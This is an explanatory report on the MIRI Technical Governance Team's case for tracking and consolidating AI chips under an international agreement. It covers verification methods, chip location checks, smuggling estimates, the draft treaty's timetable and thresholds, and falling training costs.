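# The MIRI Technical Governance Team's case for tracking and consolidating AI chips

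## What does the MIRI team argue, and why does it start with chips?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. It first worked on AI alignment, the technical problem of giving AI systems goals compatible with human survival, and has shifted towards policy and public communication since mid-2023. MIRI says its Technical Governance Team does technical research on how governments might limit dangerous AI development and check on one another. The team sees a significant chance that smarter-than-human AI will arrive before 2030, and fears that it could kill or permanently disempower everyone.

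Much of the team's work concerns AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100. Developers use thousands of them for training, which creates or changes a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. "Compute" means both this hardware and the amount of calculation it performs. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, which is about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

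The team makes its case in three papers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed methods of verification, or how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out a research agenda of about 400 questions. They want the world to build the ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, which they call an Off Switch, and eventually to use it, which they call a Halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, then drafted a treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The treaty mainly limits the size of training runs. They calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.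 The larger figure is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025.

The MIRI team argues throughout its papers that governments cannot hold each other to a limit on AI development, let alone a halt, unless they know where the world's AI chips are and have most of them in monitored facilities.

### Why inspectors have to find the chips

An agreement to limit AI needs something physical that inspectors can count. Barnett and Scher argue that chips are suitable because advanced training takes many of them, large numbers are detectable, they are easy to quantify, and few firms make them. Scher and Thiergart add that chips are excludable, meaning a government can deny someone access to them, which is much harder with a published algorithm. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise includes the size and speed of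 computing resources among the things a verification system might cover.

The AI chip supply chain depends on very few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for fabricating the advanced processors inside them. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

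Nobody can search the whole world for a secret AI project. But Scher and Thiergart reason that governments can be confident there is none if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something else. Accounting for nearly all of them is demanding because the absolute number of missing chips matters, not their share of the total. Suppose the world held five million H100s and inspectors had found 98 percent of them. The missing 2 percent would be 100,000 chips, the number Scher and Thiergart use in their example of a large training run.

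Most AI chips can handle both training and inference (running finished models), so inspectors who locate a chip still need to verify an owner's claim that it is used only for inference. They can do this in several ways, such as rerunning a sample of the declared work on hardware that both sides trust, or limiting the flow of data between groups of chips so that each group can still run a finished model but the groups cannot efficiently train one together. With today's technology, these checks require physical access to the machines so that people can install and monitor equipment. Scher and colleagues say software alone is not enough, because a chip's owner could refuse to update its firmware.

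The team's more recent work keeps to this view. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that rival states could quickly install in existing data centres. It taps the network cables and recomputes part of the work to confirm that the work ran as declared. States would not have to wait for new chips, but someone would still need to know which data centres to install the taps in.

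Scher and Thiergart distrust remote methods because they are concerned with cheating by governments, not companies. They ask how the United States and China could verify each other's conduct when either might spend billions of dollars on cheating, with the best intelligence services in the world and physical control of the chips. They therefore want verification to make a violation multiple orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Many measures that would keep a company honest fall well short of this standard.

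### Why chips and not data centres

Scher and Thiergart advised against relying on looking for data centres, although this might seem simpler because data centres are large, hot and fixed to the ground.

The team worries mainly that the data centres of concern may be small enough to miss. If developers can train one model on chips in several separate places, even a cluster of 5,000 chips becomes a concern. The team calculated in 2024 that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes. They cited a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts, and any of these could house the cluster without new power lines. A state could also use other sources of electricity, such as naval reactors. The US Navy alone has at least 100, with outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Cooling might reveal a site, but some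 H100s are air-cooled, and a state could disguise cooling that would otherwise stand out.

This gets harder every year as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that rate has held, the computing that drew 6 megawatts in late 2024 needs about 2.3 megawatts in late 2026.

The team has become somewhat more hopeful about detecting data centres. In 2024 it thought a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues judged that intelligence services could probably locate sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They were unsure about sites of 1,000 and expected those below 100 to be hard to find. The 5,000-chip cluster in the earlier report still falls in the uncertain range.

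A search for data centres would also turn up many sites that have nothing to do with AI. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and in 2024 more than 80 percent of their power went to other work. Some run classified government networks, and governments would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to those. Inspectors who did get in would be checking for AI chips anyway, so Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with the chips. The 80 percent figure is probably the most outdated of these points, given how fast companies have built AI data centres since. As AI's share rises, a search for data centres wastes less effort, though the classified sites remain a problem.

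The best reason to track chips is that they all start out in a few known places. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. More recently, Scher and colleagues reported that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which likely only two or three plants support. An inspector at the factory can record each chip before anyone has had a chance to hide it, which is much easier than finding it later. The 2024 report recommends that governments treat AI chips with a seriousness similar to that given to nuclear material, but a stray chip has few notable physical attributes and looks like any other computer part from a distance. The team therefore relies mainly on tracking, which means keeping a checked record of where each chip is from the factory onwards, and uses searches for secret data centres as a supplement. Scher and Thiergart accept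 that watching data centres may be enough for regulation within one country, where those being regulated are less determined to cheat.

### Could a chip report its own location?

If chips could reliably transmit their location, many of the visits would be unnecessary. The team draws on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. GPS is precise to within metres, but it works poorly inside a data centre and anyone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment, so IAPS prefers to estimate location by measuring communication delays.

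A server in a known place exchanges a short message with the chip and times the round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is within about 150 kilometres of the server. (In optical fibre, light moves at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so the radius is nearer 100.) Several servers give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap. Real networks add delays, and IAPS expects a precision of between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, which will often identify the country but will not identify the building.

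A cheat can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply travel faster than light. If a scheme converts delay into distance by assuming ordinary internet speeds, though, a cheat can make a distant chip seem closer by using dark fibre, which is faster private cable that carries no other traffic.

A stolen key does far more damage. Timing only locates whichever machine answers, so the chip signs its answer with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware, to show which chip answered. Someone who extracts the key can copy it to an ordinary computer near the server. That computer then answers promptly with a valid signature, so the timing measurements accurately locate it instead of the real chip, which may be training a model on another continent.

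H100s contain such a key, but it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected it. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are likely insecure against a state that has them in its own laboratory. In 2024 they estimated that new chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop and test, and more than another year to make up a large fraction of the world's stock. A faster option is to add a small secure processor beside the existing chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But installing it requires access to chips already in use, so even for this route to remote reporting, the chips must be found first.

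These dates have slipped. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by November 2025 and used an estimate of two to five additional years. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the verification report still describes better tamper-proofing as needing development.

IAPS is more optimistic. It found that a software-only version is feasible in the near future and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The two views are compatible because IAPS is mostly concerned with smugglers who carry chips into countries under export controls. It concedes that advanced adversaries could still manipulate the results, and a treaty between rivals would have to withstand such adversaries. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports growing interest in using location verification against smuggling.

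The other side may also fear what else a hidden security feature in its chips can do. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia over allegations that the company's chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A verification scheme would require roughly those features. Both governments would have to examine the design and agree that it did nothing more than it should, and Scher and Thiergart count the time needed to build that trust as part of the delay.

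### Why new chips and volunteers are not enough

Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to find existing chips as well as record new ones. New chips are easy to record, and factories make them so fast that the existing stock will soon be a small part of the total. The absolute number of existing chips still matters, because even perfect monitoring of production from tomorrow would leave today's chips untracked, and those might be enough to train a dangerous system. This argument is sound for the first years of an agreement, but how long it stays sound is less clear. Scher and colleagues say the life cycle of an AI chip is typically only a few years, so the untracked stock would shrink, though better training methods could meanwhile make each remaining chip more useful for training.

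Asking owners to declare their chips voluntarily would be easier politically, but some would refuse. The larger problem is that even honest declarations would not be believed. Without an independent way to check that declarations were complete, the United States and China would each assume the other was holding chips back.

### Why gather the chips as well?

Consolidation goes beyond tracking by bringing AI chips into a limited number of declared, monitored facilities, whoever owns them. The team also calls this centralisation, though the draft agreement would let a large data centre stay where it is and remain privately owned once monitors had access. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them over the network, as customers of cloud companies already do.

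The practical case for consolidation is that every site needs guards, cameras and inspectors, so fewer sites mean less work and fewer places for a chip to go missing. Scher and Thiergart also point out that if only a handful of governments have enough chips to break the rules, only those governments have to cooperate for the rules to hold.

The strategic case for consolidating chips is about breakout, a state's attempt to build a prohibited AI system before others can stop it. Scher and colleagues argue that consolidation limits this danger because rivals can more easily monitor concentrated chips and strike them in a crisis. A government that expects to lose its data centres soon after breaking the agreement has less reason to break it.

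An obvious objection is that the plan collects a country's most valuable computing hardware into convenient targets. The MIRI team accepts this description and counts it in the plan's favour, writing that gathering the chips would make it easier for parties to destroy them if a member persisted in violating the agreement. Whether this deters anyone depends on everyone being equally exposed. A state with a secret reserve is less exposed to attack than one that has declared all its chips, and the honest state may see that as a reason to keep a reserve too. The deterrent therefore depends on how well the parties can find undeclared chips.

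Consolidation also does little to slow a state's AI work once it has decided to cheat, because the chips already sit in large facilities, ready for use. It does give rivals earlier warning and a known place to act. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories would cause a far longer delay, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the hardware so that people could go on using existing AI models, and they rely on verification and political will to compensate for the shorter delay.

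Barnett and Scher also warn that centralised control of compute carries a major risk of authoritarian control, and they list how to avoid it among their open questions.

### How firm is the claim?

The papers qualify their case in several ways. Scher and Thiergart call knowledge of a chip's location "often a necessary step" towards verifying anything else about it. They add that strong on-chip mechanisms (security features in or beside a chip that report or limit what it does) could one day let regulators govern chips without locating them. Barnett and Scher leave open whether consolidation is necessary. They also warn that compute is a useful means of control now but may not remain one, because algorithms improve and more countries may learn to make their own chips.

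The draft agreement takes the firmest position on consolidation, but even it says the need may be temporary. Scher and colleagues write that consolidation "might not be strictly necessary" if other ways of monitoring chips become available. For now, they see no feasible alternative short of physically destroying the world's stock of AI chips. They estimate that the secure mechanisms that could change this will take two to five years to develop, which, counted from November 2025, means late 2027 to late 2030. Manufacturers would then need more time to build the mechanisms into new chips or fit them to old ones. Scher and colleagues think fitting old chips could take as little as one to two years, provided that governments are already tracking those chips.

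## How would existing chips be found and gathered?

The draft agreement of November 2025 contains the team's most detailed plan for finding and gathering existing chips. Article V gives each member state 120 days to find every covered chip cluster on its territory, list it and bring it into a declared facility. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory might have.

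### What governments and owners would have to do

A new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the work. The United States and China would oversee it through an Executive Council, on which each would hold a veto. Within the same 120 days, each state would give the inspectorate a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update the register at least every 90 days.

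Anyone who wanted to move registered chips would need the inspectorate's approval, and the state would have to give 14 days' notice. Inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could steal a chip by reporting it broken. Salvaging parts from a broken chip would also require permission.

Owners could keep using their chips, remotely if necessary, for permitted work such as running existing models. Data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if governments could secure them and install monitoring equipment, but clusters below 1,000 would have to move. The draft sets no explicit rule for sites in between, so those decisions would presumably depend on how easily inspectors could secure each site. In the United States, the government could force a move through eminent domain, its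 power to take private property for public purposes with compensation.

The declared facilities would also have to be few enough to monitor and easy to reach. One suggested test is whether inspectors can reach them within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Countries could negotiate looser terms for military and intelligence sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. This would make the agreement easier to sign but weaken inspection at the sites rivals would most want to see.

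### Why the limit is 16 H100s

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links between their machines that carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are over the limit. Home internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits per second, and few individuals own 16 H100s, so ordinary people should not break the rule by accident. The main change since November 2025 is an added memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total in 16 H100s. The team announced it in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

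The number 16 comes from the draft's limits on training. A developer would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP in advance and accept monitoring. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, twice its 16-bit rate. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so the team assumes they achieve 50 percent of this, or about 10¹⁵. Sixteen of them then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and need about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²². Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, which is two years. (The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer could not halve its total by using the lower precision.)

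The same calculation for other cluster sizes shows why the team worries most about large ones. The last column gives the draft's target for registering clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
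| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The limit therefore does not make illegal training on a small cluster impossible, only very slow.

The limit of 16 H100s could be several times higher if the only aim were to stop anyone from matching the largest models trained by late 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs by then used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about a thousand years. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling far below the frontier because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and because better algorithms keep improving the models that a given amount of computing can produce. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also mentions how capable existing models already are.

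The limit looks loose for work on existing models. The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training (further training of a finished model), which an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would pass in 73 days. Many powerful models are free to download, so someone who wanted to improve one illegally would have to wait about ten weeks rather than two years.

The team does not treat the limit as final, and the inspectorate could change it. The same limit appears in *Article II*, a parallel draft on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to a note there, the limit is twice what the book called clearly safe, but probably still safe for some time.

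### Searching at home and checking on a rival

A government that searches its own territory has police powers and full access to records. Its main problem is owners who hide their clusters or fail to declare them. A rival government has a harder problem, because the government doing the searching may itself be hiding chips.

The team therefore rates each search method separately for the two tasks, across clusters from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. In the table, a size on its own means the team considers the method very useful for clusters of that size.

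| Method | A state's own search | Rivals' check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | All sizes | All sizes |
| Sales records | 1,000 and above; some use below | All sizes |
| Inspections | 100 and above; some use at 16 | 100 and above; some use at 16 |
| Interviews | 100 and above; some use at 16 | Some use at all sizes |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and above; some use at 1,000 | 10,000 and above; some use at 1,000 |
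| Power use | Some use at 10,000 and above | 10,000 and above |
| Payments to owners | 100 and below; some use at 1,000 | Some use at all sizes |
| Black-market monitoring | 100 and below; some use at 1,000 | 10,000 and below |
| Sting operations | 100 and below | None |
| Location-reporting firmware | Some use at 100 and below | Some use at 100 and below |
| Whistleblowers | Some use at all sizes | All sizes |

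A government would start its domestic search by legally requiring owners to declare every cluster above the limit. Officials would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a company had bought 2,000 chips and declared 1,200, inspectors would visit. They would easily recognise a large data centre from the inside by its rows of server racks and cooling equipment.

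Sales records are less helpful for finding clusters of 100 or fewer chips, presumably because small batches pass through resellers and second-hand buyers. For these, the team proposes relying more on payments and police work. A government could buy chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into a monitored facility. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret. Undercover officers could pose as buyers or sellers.

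Officials could interview the technicians who build and cool data centres. They could also require any chip that receives a software update to start reporting its location. The team gives location reporting a minor role because owners can refuse updates.

Rivals can do some checking without permission. Satellites can detect the buildings, substations and waste heat of sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which show up even in public satellite images. A state could bury the lines, but satellites would detect the digging. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter to confirm that nobody had turned it into a data centre. Governments can also share electricity data more readily than most intelligence.

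Below 10,000 H100-equivalents, rivals would depend much more on records and human sources. Even a secret government project has probably bought chips from ordinary suppliers at some point, so sales records may reveal it. Rivals would also watch smuggling networks in case a state had acquired chips through them. The team considers whistleblowers more valuable to rivals than to domestic authorities, because foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn about a secret project. It expects some to come forward, reasoning that governments would only sign such an agreement if fear of AI were already widespread. That seems plausible for a company's staff, but less so for military staff chosen for their discretion.

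These ratings are the team's judgements, and nobody has tested the methods in a real search for AI chips. Some of the ratings are hard to explain. Sales records score higher for rivals than for domestic authorities at 100 chips and below, although the plan would let foreign inspectors see only samples of them. Mandatory reporting gets the top rating for rivals at every size, even though rivals fear false declarations. The reports are useful to them mainly as claims to check against other evidence.

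### The timetable

The plan deals with the largest clusters first because they could finish an illegal training run soonest and are the easiest to find. Before the agreement takes effect, governments should locate their clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, train staff, and prepare buildings for relocated chips.

On day 1, domestic officials and foreign inspectors would go to every site above 10,000 to stop anyone from removing chips. Most of these sites could keep running existing models. By day 10, the authorities would have found and begun monitoring everything above 1,000. By day 100, they would have reached everything above 100, and foreign inspectors would be accompanying the smaller clusters to their new sites. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take until year 2.

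These deadlines closely match the time that clusters need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only at the bottom of each size range. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs 12 days, and the authorities should have found it by day 10. A cluster of 9,000 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 31 hours, but the deadline for finding it is also day 10, so it could complete seven illegal runs before then. The plan therefore depends heavily on governments preparing in advance.

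Most chips would come under monitoring early, even though most clusters would not, because a few huge sites hold most of the world's AI chips. In a hypothetical country with ten data centres of 50,000 chips each and a thousand clusters of 50 chips each, inspectors who reached the ten large sites on day 1 would secure 91 percent of the chips but only 1 percent of the clusters. The team's projection assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large items account for most of the total. The team fitted the curve to data on AI supercomputers that Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published in 2025. Such data are likely to be better for large, well-known machines than for small clusters, so the number of small clusters is probably the least certain part of the projection.

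The timetable in the appendix also appears to conflict with Article V of the agreement, which requires states to locate, list and consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days. The timetable allows until year 2 for the smallest clusters.

One way to reconcile the 120-day and two-year timelines is to distinguish declaring a cluster from finding an undeclared one. Under the appendix, owners would report all covered clusters by day 100, and the authorities could spend the rest of the two years looking for any that owners had hidden or overlooked. This only partly works, because Article V requires states to locate and gather the clusters, not just collect reports. The team also accepts in its commentary that gathering could take longer than locating, since states may have to build more data centre space first.

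Because of this inconsistency, a state that was honestly behind schedule would be in breach of the agreement on day 121, and its rivals could not easily tell its backlog from deliberate concealment. The version with the 2026 memory limit still contains both deadlines. Negotiators could fix this by setting one deadline for declarations and a later one for moving the chips.

### New chips

Searches would achieve little if factories kept supplying unrecorded chips. Article VI therefore requires monitoring of chip production, and MIRI says unmonitored factories would have to shut down.

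The team suggests monitoring each stage of production. One set of plants makes the main processors and another makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A packaging plant joins the two, and the finished chip then goes through testing and into a server. If inspectors count parts at each stage, they can compare the totals to find out whether any processors left one plant and never reached the next. Inspectors would also track the lithography machines that the processor plants depend on.

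Once a chip was in a server, the rules on transfers would apply. The inspectorate would approve the shipment and could observe it, and the receiving state would add the chips to its register. This would create a continuous record from the factory to the data centre.

The same factories also make chips for phones and other products, so inspectors would have to tell the AI chips apart from the rest. The team says this is easy for now, because AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. It also expects that monitoring China's smaller but growing supply chain would be feasible.

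Member states could normally sell chips to each other, which gives countries a reason to join. The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips, because a factory outlasts the chips it makes and the team worries that a state might join, build up its own industry and then leave. The Executive Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year to prevent stockpiling. If monitoring production proved impossible, the fallback would be to ban new AI chips.

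Taiwan, where TSMC is based, might be unable to join the agreement as a state. The team points out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but still accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The team suggests a similar arrangement for chip factories.

### How good are the precedents?

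The team draws on arms-control treaties throughout the draft, but cautions that these treaties show only that such measures are possible, not that they would work for AI.

START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, is the best precedent for two rivals inspecting each other. The two sides told each other where their declared weapons were and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. But those weapons were large and belonged to the military, and the treaty allowed each side only 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. AI chips number in the millions, mostly belong to companies, and are small enough to carry by hand.

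The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that many states can declare sensitive factories and let inspectors in. Its members have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. A destroyed factory needs little further attention, but AI data centres would continue to operate, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing for as long as the agreement lasted.

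Nuclear inspections are a closer match, because they let countries use a dangerous technology for peaceful purposes under supervision. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. But its inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them, whereas the draft agreement would require the two leading AI powers to open their most valuable facilities to each other. The IAEA also had decades to build its system, and nuclear material emits radiation that instruments can detect.

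The most useful examples of monitoring private businesses are domestic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present.

The draft also borrows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council's members vote to stop it. Under Article III of the draft, an inspection instead needs approval from the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Taken alone, that article would let the United States or China, the two countries whose secret projects the team fears most, block an inspection on its own territory.

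## Could hidden chips or cheaper training defeat the plan?

Inspectors would probably never find every chip, even if no government blocked inspections. The plan can tolerate some missing chips, but how many depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and that amount is falling.

### How many chips might stay hidden?

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how many chips are already missing from official records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. The newsletter ChinaTalk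 had earlier estimated 452,000.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first used indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly went missing or were diverted. It discounted this figure for false or overstated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. Separately, it estimated how many vendors sell banned chips inside China and how much each one sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10 to 80 percent.

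Customs records also point to large-scale smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted chips were still reaching China in September 2026.

Counting chips can be difficult even when the manufacturer helps. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

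Chips smuggled into China could still be brought under the agreement. Smugglers hid them from the United States, and selling them inside China is legal, so Chinese officials could probably find many of them if they wanted to. But if China wanted a secret reserve, these chips would be an obvious choice, because American sales records list them as being outside China.

One member of the MIRI team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored, and thinks this is probably too few to be a major concern. The range is too wide to support much confidence in that conclusion. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the hidden chips could all work together, 10,000 H100s would need 19 months to match that, but 500,000 would need 12 days. The team expects the number of hidden chips to fall as they wear out, though it knows of no good estimate of how quickly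 that happens.

### Would anyone notice a secret state project?

MIRI calls cheating by member states a common objection, and in November 2025 it published a reply that proposes combining many imperfect checks. A secret project needs chips, electricity, buildings and skilled researchers, and any of these could expose it. If five independent checks each had a 30 percent chance of detecting a project, it would have a 17 percent chance of escaping all five.

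In practice, the checks are not independent, because a government that buys through smugglers and picks loyal staff weakens several of them at once. The calculation is therefore more reliable for a company hiding chips from its own government than for a government hiding them from a rival.

The team also argues that leaders who expected superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) to kill everyone would spend billions of dollars on better checks and threaten to destroy any AI facility they could not inspect. That may be true, but the plan depends on successive US and Chinese governments continuing to hold that belief, possibly for decades.

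### What about countries that do not join?

Scher and colleagues accept that the leading powers cannot stop and hope that others follow. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to outsiders, and would offer access to computing for permitted work to countries that joined. The draft would also allow sanctions. If these failed, MIRI says members could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

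The team compares this to nuclear non-proliferation and points to the sanctions on North Korea, an awkward example because North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has survived that failure, but it would not survive a single failure to prevent superintelligence if the team is right about the danger.

The chip supply chain is a better reason for optimism. North Korea could make plutonium at home, but no country can currently make advanced AI chips without help from the United States, China or their close allies. A country outside that group would have to smuggle them in, and a small country would struggle to hide a large stock. Grunewald mentions a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total.

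### Could small clusters work together?

Training normally needs very fast connections because the chips constantly combine their results. In distributed training, chips in separate places each work on part of the data and share results less often, so slower connections are enough. Smaller clusters that could do little alone can then contribute to a large training run. Governments therefore have to worry about them too, since the danger comes from the total number of chips working together, wherever they are.

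MIRI added a memory limit to the draft in April 2026. It estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way, but the limit does not make each site easier to detect.

### How quickly is training getting cheaper?

Even if governments found every large cluster, a fixed limit would weaken as training became more efficient. A training run at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 16 H100s two years. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, it would have fallen by a factor of 27, so the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days, and a single H100 could do it in about 14 months.

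The real rate may be much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at how models from 2023 to 2025 scored on a general index of AI ability. For each of several scores, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 60-fold a year according to a weighted average of these lines, and 16-fold according to the median. Taking other research into account, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

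The table shows how long 16 H100s would need, at three of these rates, to match a model that takes them two years today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 244 days | 81 days | 27 days |
| 20-fold | 37 days | 44 hours | 2 hours |
| 60-fold | 12 days | 5 hours | 5 minutes |

The fastest rates probably could not continue for three years, so the five-minute figure is not a forecast. But a single year of progress at the 60-fold rate would make the limit of 16 chips far too loose.

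These rates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly it gets cheaper to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most advanced models. Catching up is easier because followers can copy known methods and train on the answers of stronger models. A fast catch-up rate therefore suggests that a small cluster could soon reproduce a known dangerous model. It is weaker evidence that the cluster could build something more capable than any existing model.

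Researchers disagree widely about the rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a rate of several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but says that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The 60-fold figure may be too high because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and some test answers may have leaked into the training data.

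The disagreement affects how soon the draft's limits would need to fall, but even the threefold rate would undermine them within a few years. The draft is a year old, so at the threefold rate, a run at its ceiling today could match a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from late 2025. At the 20-fold rate, it could match one of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the compute used for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The inspectorate could lower the ceiling, but it would first need to know how fast training efficiency was improving.

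### Why ban research as well?

If the limits had to keep falling, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think this would be wrong and might not be possible. They want to slow progress by banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

Sudden advances are another reason for the ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2. That gain equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, and a similar advance during a halt might come with little warning. Researchers could also discover a different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips, and chip monitoring would then offer little protection.

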